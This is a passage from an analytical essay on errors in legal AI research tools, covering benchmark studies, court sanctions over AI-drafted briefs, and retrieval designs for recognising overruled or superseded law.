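Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case and left out the citation. One question concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a request for a remedy such as an injunction also decide related claims for damages. Westlaw described the doctrine correctly, with a citation, and then added an exception without one. The wording of the exception appeared only in a search result listed below the answer, a 2003 Missouri appeals court decision that the Missouri Supreme Court had rejected on this issue in 2004.

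Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool wrote the answer first, then added citations in a second pass that suppressed any case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. They never saw the tool cite a red-flagged case, although it sometimes discussed one. If they are right, the tool applied KeyCite to the citations but not to the answer itself. An overruled rule could therefore stay in the answer without the citation that gave the reader the best chance of noticing the problem. Only Thomson Reuters could confirm this explanation, because the system is closed.

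A tool can also get the law wrong when every case it cites is still valid. In one answer, Lexis+ AI treated the question of how an employee must prove retaliation for taking medical leave as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit. It cited a decision that Magesh and colleagues identify as controlling, but gave equal weight to older lower-court rulings that took a different view.

The tools handled some changes in the law well. One question relied on an ambiguity that the Supreme Court had recognised in 2010 in the time limit for certain whistleblower claims. Lexis+ AI generated an explanation that Congress had since amended the statute, with a citation to the updated section.

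### Limits of the study and the companies' replies

Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions because those most need research and because the companies had made strong claims. Their rates therefore do not estimate how often the tools failed in ordinary use. With 202 questions, each rate is uncertain by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in either direction. Graders also counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, although Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that such a case might still help a lawyer begin a search.

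Some of the correct answers have also changed. Practical Law said that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. This was wrong in April 2024 because the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban on possession unconstitutional, and the article the tool cited explained this. The same answer would have been right after the Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024.

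Both companies disputed the results. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower hallucination rate and offered to work with the Stanford researchers on benchmarks, according to *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in the online legal research magazine LLRX. The company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after Magesh and colleagues released their first results. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the test and said it promised linked citations free of hallucinations, "not perfection."

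Thomson Reuters' internal tests could be right, since the company knows what its customers ask and Magesh and colleagues did not. But a lower error rate on easier questions would be consistent with the published results, and outsiders cannot check the internal figures because the company has not released them.

The advertising has changed since then. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares archived web pages and finds that LexisNexis changed "Hallucination-Free" citations to "Trustworthy" ones in the title of a 2024 post. Thomson Reuters and vLex, which makes the research tool Vincent AI, also softened their wording. The article argues that it is foolish to cite the Stanford rates against these companies in 2026. This is fair about the rates, because the study predates both Protégé, which LexisNexis introduced in January 2025, and CoCounsel Legal,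 which Thomson Reuters launched that August, and the underlying language models have improved greatly.

### A later test of other products

*VLAIR* (2025) is a more recent comparison by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions from American law firms to three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing its source. Vals AI discarded one question because of a wording error.

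Vals AI scored the legal tools at 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT at 80% and the lawyers at 71%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). These scores can't be compared with the 2024 rates to measure progress, because the products, questions and grading all differ. Vals AI also gave partial credit, so a score of 80% could mean that one answer in five was completely wrong, or that three in five had minor faults and scored two points out of three.

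LawSites also reports that neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis opted into the test, and that vLex withdrew before publication, which the terms allowed any company to do. The results therefore come only from companies that were willing to have them published. Vals AI discloses that at least one of these companies is its customer.

Sources had a separate score for "authoritativeness", on which the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%. This sounds like a measure of whether answers rested on binding law, but the grading guide was lenient. Graders could give two points out of three for citations to a lower court, to a court that doesn't bind, or to law that a legislature had since amended or replaced. The overall score was 50% accuracy, 40% authoritativeness and 10% presentation. An answer with the right conclusion, perfect presentation and a superseded citation could therefore score:

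50 + 40 × 2/3 + 10 = 86.7

If the superseded law also made the conclusion wrong, accuracy would fall to zero and the total to 36.7. The test penalises serious errors, but readers cannot tell from the published averages how often a tool relied on superseded or non-binding law.

Each question also included an instruction such as "Search California primary law", because some products let users filter by jurisdiction. The tools therefore seldom had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied, which is part of identifying binding authority. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

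Vals AI's sample questions include two about recent changes. One asked for the "new threshold amounts" in an updated rule on commodity trading, and every participant scored at least 98%. The other asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, written in March 2025, listed three states but noted that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July. None of the legal tools mentioned Colorado, so they all missed the repeal. ChatGPT found the two states whose laws were still in effect, but cited only an article. Only the commodity question indicated that the rule had changed, but the hospital question also required a search of all 50 states, so the difference in results may have more than one cause.

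A randomized trial suggests that search can help people as well as models. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete legal tasks in late 2024. Work done with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database, contained hallucinations about as often as work done without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without search produced better analysis but more hallucinations. The trial measured the students' finished work, so it doesn't show how often Vincent AI's own answers were wrong.

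### Errors that reached the courts

Court decisions provide more recent evidence about the large companies' products. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer appealed his client's sentence, which was longer because the client had played a leading role in drug trafficking. The judges became suspicious of the lawyer's main brief because its file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Thomson Reuters' AI platform, and the lawyer admitted that his staff had used it to draft both his briefs.

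All the sources the judges questioned were real, but three quotations from them were invented. The briefs also misdescribed two of the Sixth Circuit's own decisions. They claimed the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. They also cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, when that defendant had conceded the point and won on a narrower one.

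The court removed the lawyer from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It cited Magesh and colleagues for the point that tools from trusted companies can also be inaccurate.

*Farris* did not involve overruled law, and a citator would not have caught these errors because it does not check whether a brief describes a case correctly. The lawyer conceded that the false quotations came from AI, but he also spent six hours revising the first draft, so the opinion is not a reliable test of CoCounsel's output.

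Blame is even harder to assign in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance dispute. Today's General Counsel's *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (2025) reports that nine of the 27 citations in a brief were flawed and that at least two of the cases did not exist. An order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) traces the errors to an outline written with AI. According to the ABA Journal, the lawyer responsible said he used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, so his statement does not show which one produced the fake cases. His side lost the request that the brief supported and had to pay $31,100, according to *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys' AI Briefing Errors* (Mealey's, 2025).

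LLRX's article on marketing describes another lawyer who told a court that he had relied on LexisNexis' assurances about citation accuracy. The court fined him $3,500.

Cases like these show that errors still occur, but not how often, because nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers have written with the same tools. They also over-represent errors that are easy to find. A judge can discover an invented case in seconds by searching for it. A brief that relied on *Casey* through *Reynolds* would cite a real case with a positive symbol, and on a less famous subject than abortion, the judge and the opposing lawyer might both miss the error.

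## Ways of adding authority to retrieval, and what each requires

A lawyer who reads an answer based on *Reynolds* can catch the error by tracing the rule back to *Casey* and checking whether that case is still good law. Developers have tried to build parts of that check into retrieval. Some methods need only a date or a list of citations for each document, while others need a record of every act that has changed the law.

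### Adding authority to the score

A developer can leave the search as it is and change only the ranking. Each passage gets an authority score between 0 and 1, and the system ranks passages by a weighted sum:

score = w × similarity + (1 − w) × authority

In the warrant example, the overruled 2015 opinion would have an authority of 0. The 2023 opinion that overruled it and the unrelated opinion about hotel rooms are in force, so each would have an authority of 1.

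| Passage | Similarity | Authority | Score, w = 0.9 | Score, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 opinion, overruled | 0.96 | 0 | 0.864 | 0.672 |
| Opinion about hotel rooms | 0.80 | 1 | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| 2023 opinion that overrules it | 0.60 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.720 |

With w = 0.9, the overruled opinion still ranks first. With w = 0.7, the 2023 opinion ranks above it, but the opinion about hotel rooms ranks first even though it doesn't answer the question.

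The 2015 and 2023 opinions swap ranks at a w of about 0.74, but that threshold applies only to this pair. If the superseded passage's similarity is higher by g, w must be below 1/(1 + g) for the valid passage to rank first. Since g could be as large as 1, only a w below 0.5 guarantees this for every pair. Even at 0.5, a valid opinion on an unrelated subject (similarity 0) would score 0.50 and outrank an excellent textbook chapter (similarity 0.95, authority 0), which would score 0.475.

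Superseded sources should be handled by a rule rather than by an authority bonus in the ranking. A developer who uses a citator to check whether the 2015 opinion has been overruled can also look up which opinion overruled it. Whenever the search finds the 2015 opinion, the system can then fetch the 2023 one and mark the older one as overruled, regardless of their similarity scores. Bacellar's two-stage system works roughly this way. Weighted ranking makes more sense for choosing among persuasive sources, since a court can give one of them somewhat more weight than another.

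### Counting citations

If nobody has recorded which cases are still good law, a developer may try to estimate authority from citations. Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025) did this for fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their collection has 209 cases from 51 American courts.

One prototype measures authority with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that gives a page a higher score if other high-scoring pages link to it. It uses two PageRank scores, one based on the citations between opinions and the other on the routes of appeal between courts. The prototype rescales both scores and the text similarity to run from 0 to 1, then adds them up with weights that the user chooses.

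Ho and colleagues tested the ranking on 20 unresolved copyright complaints. When the ranking used only similarity, the retrieved opinions had an average similarity of 0.753 and an average PageRank of 0.026. With equal weights on all three parts, similarity fell to 0.521 and PageRank rose to 0.213. The rise in PageRank was nearly inevitable, because the ranking rewarded it. The researchers did not measure whether the legal analysis improved, and they acknowledge that the loss of similarity might make it worse.

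A much-cited case can also be void. In its simplest form, an opinion's PageRank is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over every opinion q that cites p

N is the number of opinions, L(q) is the number of citations in q, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose a collection contains only the 2015 warrant opinion, a 2019 opinion that cites it, and the 2023 opinion that overrules it. Nothing cites the two later opinions, so each scores 0.15/3 = 0.05. The 2015 opinion scores 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.135. Without the 2023 opinion's citation, it would score 0.0925. The citation in the overruling opinion therefore raises the 2015 opinion's score by nearly half, because the formula counts every citation as support.

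New decisions have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues note that *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that most scholars consider highly significant, has had little time to collect citations. A developer could count the later decisions that follow a case and subtract those that reject it, but this requires labels for how each later court treated the case, which is the work a citator's editors do.

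### Preferring newer documents

Dates are easier to obtain than treatments. Gade and Jetcheva (2024), in *It's About Time*, added a recency score to Atlas, an earlier retrieval-augmented model:

recency = α / (time of the question − time of the document)

Here α sets how much recency matters. Their system rescales the result to the same range as the similarity scores and adds the two. It also excludes any document dated after the question.

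A test of adding recency to Atlas's retrieval used 128 questions about tennis, such as who won the US Open women's final, and a collection of about 50,000 match reports. The questions were about matches from 2019, but one version of the test dated the questions 2019 and the other dated them 2020. With 64 training examples, Atlas answered 74.7% correctly when the years matched and 40.9% when they didn't, because the matching year in the text had helped it. The version with recency scored 75.8% and 68.4%.

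This is a large improvement on a task designed so that recency is the right rule. The correct answer is always the latest matching tournament before the question's date, and no result has a special scope or overrules another.

The formula would work less well for law. Suppose the collection has a newsletter from last week, an opinion from three years ago and the eleven-year-old opinion it overruled. With α = 1 and time in days, their recency scores are 0.143, 0.0009 and 0.0002. The gap between the newsletter and the newer opinion is more than 200 times the gap between the two opinions, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio. The method would therefore strongly favour the newsletter but barely separate the two opinions. A formula that declined more slowly would reduce this problem, but the newsletter would still have the highest recency score.

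Dates can also be missing or misleading. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how models answer questions about time, attributes some retrieval failures to missing timestamps, a bias towards recent documents, and differences between a document's date and the date of the events it describes.

### Filtering by place, date and status

A filter excludes passages before the search ranks them. It needs more information than a recency score does, because someone has to record the issuer of each source, whom it covers, and the dates on which its force began and ended. The system then searches only passages that meet two conditions:

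- The source can bind the person or court in question.
- start date ≤ relevant date ≤ end date

For the expenses policies, assuming that the 2025 policy covers only London, the record could look like this:

| Passage | Office | In force from | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| £140 limit | London | 1 January 2023 | 31 December 2024 |
| £140 limit | Dublin | 1 January 2023 | No end date |
| £110 limit | London | 1 January 2025 | No end date |

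The employee in London, the colleague in Dublin and the auditor checking a London trip from 2024 can now type the same question and get £110, £140 and £140 respectively. The newsletter about cheap hotels has no entry in the record, so it cannot replace any of these answers.

Somebody first had to read the notice of replacement and enter an end date for London but not for Dublin. The system also needs the office and the date of the trip, neither of which is in the question. It could take the office from the user's account, but the user would often have to supply the date.

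*VersionRAG* provides good evidence that filters help when a collection contains many versions of the same text. In its main test, on software documentation, a language model identified the document and version each question was about, and the system searched only that version. With GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, ordinary dense retrieval answered 40.5% of 869 questions correctly, compared with 85.5% for the system with a filter.

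Choosing the right fields for a legal filter is harder. Barron, Eren and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Legal Knowledge and AI*, built a system for New Mexico from the state's constitution, statutes, and the opinions of its Supreme Court and Court of Appeals. This collection excludes Texas decisions, but it also excludes US Supreme Court decisions, which bind New Mexico's courts on federal law. A filter therefore needs a list of the bodies that can bind the user's court, not just the name of a state.

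Removing an overruled opinion doesn't guarantee that the search will return its replacement, either. In the warrant example, filtering out the 2015 opinion moves the 2023 one from third place to second, so a search with k = 2 finds it. But in Bacellar's test with share-trading records, the notice that cancelled a permission ranked about 450th on average, and removing the permission would have moved the notice up only one place.

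The old document may also be needed to explain the change. An employee who asks why finance rejected part of a £140 claim needs to see both limits and the notice of replacement. A system that has hidden the 2015 opinion can't help a lawyer who asks whether it is still good law. A better design would keep superseded passages in the collection, label them, and link each one to the document that superseded it. The model could then describe the old rule without presenting it as current.

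A filter also checks the status of a document, not the status of every rule the document mentions, so it would let through *Reynolds* along with its description of *Casey*.

### Keeping versions and the changes between them

*VersionRAG* also tested questions that a filter alone can't answer well. For example, Python's documentation describes a setting called PYTHON_PRESITE in version 3.13 but not in 3.12. To find out when Python added it, a system has to compare the two versions, because the page for 3.13 doesn't show that the setting was missing before.

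The full system makes this comparison in advance. It groups the versions of each document in order and stores every passage with its version number. Software then finds the differences between consecutive versions, and a language model writes descriptions of them, which the system stores as separate items. When a question is about a change, the system looks up these descriptions instead of searching the documents.

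These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini with and without the stored changes:

| Question about | Without stored changes | With stored changes |
|---|---|---|
| The content of a document | 95% | 95% |
| Which versions exist | 99% | 99% |
| A change that a list of changes mentions | 83% | 97% |
| A change that no document mentions | 59% | 86% |

Without the stored changes, about 88% of the failures on questions about changes were confident wrong answers rather than refusals. Users are unlikely to notice such errors, which is a strong reason to store changes explicitly.

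The system keeps its versions in a graph, a database of items and the links between them, but the graph itself made little difference. On the same index, the simple filter scored 85.5% and the graph without stored changes scored 86.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing which version each passage belonged to.

A second test used 355 dated versions of five UK statutes. The same model answered 24.5% of 547 questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, 70.4% with versions, and 74.8% with both versions and stored changes. The improvement is large, but a language model wrote the questions and answers, and no lawyer reviewed them. Some of the changes were also easier to find than intended. In a check of ten legal questions about changes supposedly not mentioned in any document, nine of the changes appeared in notes to an earlier version of the statute.

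The method works fairly well even with gaps in the version history. When only 26% of the software versions remained, the system named the exact version that made a change for 19.6% of questions, but it correctly named the surviving versions on either side of the change for 85.0%. A legal retrieval system could likewise answer that a rule changed between 2010 and 2015, which is less precise but still true.

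These tests mostly measure whether a system can find the version a question refers to, and do not measure whether it can work out which version governs a dispute. *VersionRAG* leaves to future work the rules on when a statute is in force. Its design also assumes that versions follow one another in a single line. The firm's expenses rules have not done so since January 2025, when the London and Dublin rules split into separate branches.

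### Recording the acts that change the law

A list of versions shows that a text changed, but not what gave the new text its legal force. *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) proposes recording both. In its design, each provision has a permanent entry linked to all its dated versions. Each amendment or repeal also has an entry, called an action, which links the provision that made the change to the version it ended and the version it created.

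For example, the opening text of Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution has one permanent entry. The action for the amendment that added housing ends the original version on 14 February 2000 and starts the next one on 15 February. If a user asks whether the right to housing existed in 1999, the search only has to find Article 6. The system then picks the version by date and returns the original text, even though a later version matches the question better.

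The design also makes amendments easier to find. Software writes a sentence describing each action, including which law it changed, when, and the new wording, and embeds that sentence like any other passage. An amending act may share few words with a question about the constitution, but this description names both the constitution and the article. Unchanged provisions keep their existing versions, so amending one provision doesn't add identical copies of the others to the search.

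de Martim did not test the design and left this to future work. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, the 2026 paper in which de Martim makes the broader case for it, doesn't contain a benchmark either. It describes three ways in which legal retrieval fails:

- *Mereological blindness* is returning a passage without the other parts of the law that complete its meaning, as with the item in Article 150 on religious bodies.
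- *Diachronic blindness* is failing to establish which version of a rule, or which interpretation of it, applied on a given date.
- *Causal opacity* is failing to show which official acts gave the text its force.

de Martim responds with four design commitments. "Ontological primacy" means that the system's basic units are laws, provisions and versions, with text attached to them, rather than passages with labels. "Event reification" means that every act that changes the law has its own entry, as actions do. "Deterministic interaction protocols" are fixed operations for consulting the record, which always return the same result for the same request.

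The fourth commitment, "bitemporal correctness", is to record separately when a rule is in effect and when the official record shows it. Suppose the finance director announces on 10 February that a new hotel limit applies from 1 January. An employee who asked on 20 January about the limit for a trip was told the old figure, which the record still showed. An auditor needs to know both that the new limit covered the trip and that the employee could not have known this when asking. A system with one date per rule can represent only one of these facts.

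For a provision r, a date T and a legal context c, the system would look up:

statesAt(r, T, c) = the versions and interpretations of r that are valid on T in context c

The system should also be able to list the acts that led to each result, starting with the first enactment. For Brazil's presumption of innocence, the list would contain the 1988 text and the decisions of 2009, 2016 and 2019, along with the earlier decision of 1991. This context is needed to interpret a 2024 decision in which Brazil's Supreme Court held that people convicted by a jury can start serving their sentences immediately. That decision made an exception based on a different clause and left the general rule of 2019 in place.

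Keeping such a record takes a lot of work, because lawyers have to fit each law into the structure, check the result, and update it after every amendment and important ruling. De Martim considers this work worthwhile for high-stakes uses and ordinary search adequate for informal or exploratory research. *VersionRAG* supports part of the proposal by showing that recording versions and changes helps, but nobody seems to have measured how much the full chain of official acts would add.

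### Letting an agent check the record

A system can also leave these checks to an agent. Before relying on a case, the agent would look it up in a citator, open any later decision that treated it negatively, and check whether that decision affected the point at issue. If the case takes its rule from an older one, as *Reynolds* does from *Casey*, the agent would have to check the older case too.

de Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, specifies a set of tools for agents that consult a legal record. The agent can ask for the version of a provision valid on a date, the provisions above it in the hierarchy, the history of acts that changed it, or everything that a particular act changed. It cannot write its own database queries. A query that leaves out the condition on dates would still run and return real law, so neither the agent nor the user might notice that some of the results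 were out of date.

In this design, the language model still interprets the question, helps find the right provision and writes the answer, and it can make mistakes at each step. For instance, it might make a valid request about the wrong statute. But the system logs every request and result, so a lawyer could see which statute and version the agent consulted. *Deterministic Legal Agents* is a specification and does not report how often agents using the tools get the law right.

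Related tests from 2025 and 2026 give only indirect evidence, because none compared the same agent with and without a legal citator. Akarajaradwong and colleagues' results suggest that good records help when a tool applies them automatically. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent outperforms search alone when it can open and compare documents. But agents may not query dates unless prompted, as Fan and colleagues found, and they may rely on an incorrect record, as models did in Shah and colleagues' test.

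de Martim makes a similar point about the order of an agent's steps. To find the rule that applied on a past date, an agent has to get the version of the text in force, check whether a binding decision had changed its interpretation, and check whether anything had superseded either one. An agent with three reliable tools can still skip a step and give a fluent wrong answer. A developer can prevent this by making the whole sequence a single operation, or by having separate software reject an answer if a check is missing.

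### Whether better models would be enough

de Martim argues that the problem is architectural, by which he means that better embeddings cannot close the gap between finding similar text and establishing which law is valid. He describes training larger or more specialised legal models as a separate bet. It may improve their performance on legal tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that they have the right version of the law or can show where its force comes from.

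This is convincing for a system that runs a single similarity search. Overruling the 2015 warrant opinion doesn't change its similarity score, so even a better model at the end of the process may receive no evidence that the opinion was overruled.

This argument is less convincing for agents. An overruling is itself a document, so a capable model can search for later decisions and read them to check whether a rule has changed. Models have also improved greatly since many of the published tests. A model given the complete documentation for Python 3.12 and 3.13 could compare them, much as VersionRAG's own software does in advance, so *VersionRAG* goes too far when it states that no retriever could supply an unmentioned change, however much text the model can read. The tests also used only relatively small models, none of which could open and compare versions freely.

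The filter and the graph performed almost equally well, which is another reason to doubt elaborate designs. A company with two expenses policies needs only a few correct dates, and a knowledge graph would be a waste of money. A graph is easier to justify for a constitution with more than 130 amendments, because working out the text from scratch for every question is slow and error-prone.

The two views overlap, because "good metadata" includes much of what de Martim wants to record. A strong model may use complete metadata well without a special architecture. When metadata is missing, an agent has to work out the status of each source from the documents, and a user can't easily tell whether it succeeded. Whether to require fixed checks then depends on how much harm an unnoticed error would do. A lawyer filing a brief has good reason to want them, even if the agent would have made the same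 checks unprompted nine times out of ten.

### When the record has no clear answer

Some questions are still hard even with a complete collection and a careful record. Suppose the firm's 2024 handbook for overseas assignments lets staff claim £200 a night, and the 2025 policy replaces "all earlier expenses policies". It isn't clear whether the handbook counts as an expenses policy. Tacit repeal raises the same difficulty, because nobody has stated which earlier rule the new one displaces.

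Similarity search and language models can help find such conflicts, but a system should not record their guesses as established facts. De Martim recommends that the system wait for an official decision recognising the repeal, or tell the user that the point needs legal interpretation. If a court rules in 2026 that a statute lost its force in 2020, the record needs both dates.

To represent partial overruling, a system needs a record for each point of law rather than for each case. Someone has to divide an opinion into its holdings and decide which ones a later court rejected, and lawyers may disagree about both steps. Two panels of the same court may also hold conflicting interpretations at the same time. De Martim suggests storing both interpretations, each with the court and circumstances to which it applies, because choosing one would misrepresent the law.

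A court may also face several binding decisions that point in different directions. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, give a formal procedure for this. Their model records which courts rank above which, which courts bind which, when each case was decided, and which earlier cases are relevant to the new one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the relevant earlier decisions by courts that bind the present court.
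2. Remove those that a court with the power to do so has overruled.
3. Remove the present court's own decisions that wrongly ignored a binding precedent. Lawyers call such decisions *per incuriam*.
4. Among the rest, take those of the highest court, and follow the most recent.

In a simplified version of their example, based on the English courts, the High Court has to decide a new case. The earlier cases are, from oldest to newest:

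| Case | Court | Winner | Effect on the High Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supreme Court | Plaintiff | None, because B overruled it |
| B | Supreme Court | Defendant | None, because the new case has a fact in the plaintiff's favour that B lacked |
| C | Court of Appeal | Plaintiff | Binding, although it wrongly ignored B |
| D | Court of Appeal | Defendant | Binding, and more recent than C |

The High Court must follow D and find for the defendant. Simply preferring the highest court would pick a Supreme Court decision that doesn't apply, and simply preferring the newest case could pick a decision by a court that can't bind the High Court, so neither rule can safely replace the procedure.

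Di Florio and colleagues prove that the procedure gives exactly one answer if at least one binding decision remains and no two of the highest court's remaining decisions are simultaneous. They treat decisions from the same day, or even the same week, as simultaneous, because the second court may not have had time to read the first court's reasons. If two such decisions conflict, the procedure returns both outcomes.

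A unique answer can still rest on a mistake. If D did not exist, the High Court would have to follow C, because in this model a lower court cannot disregard a higher court's decision even when that decision ignored a binding precedent.

The proof also assumes that relevance has already been judged. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of model, leaves the definition of relevance open. A language model could propose which cases are relevant, and ordinary software could apply the rules on courts and dates, but a wrong judgment of relevance would then lead to a wrong result even if the software applied the rules correctly. Di Florio and colleagues' model also gives each case a single outcome, so it cannot directly represent a partly overruled case such as *Roe*.
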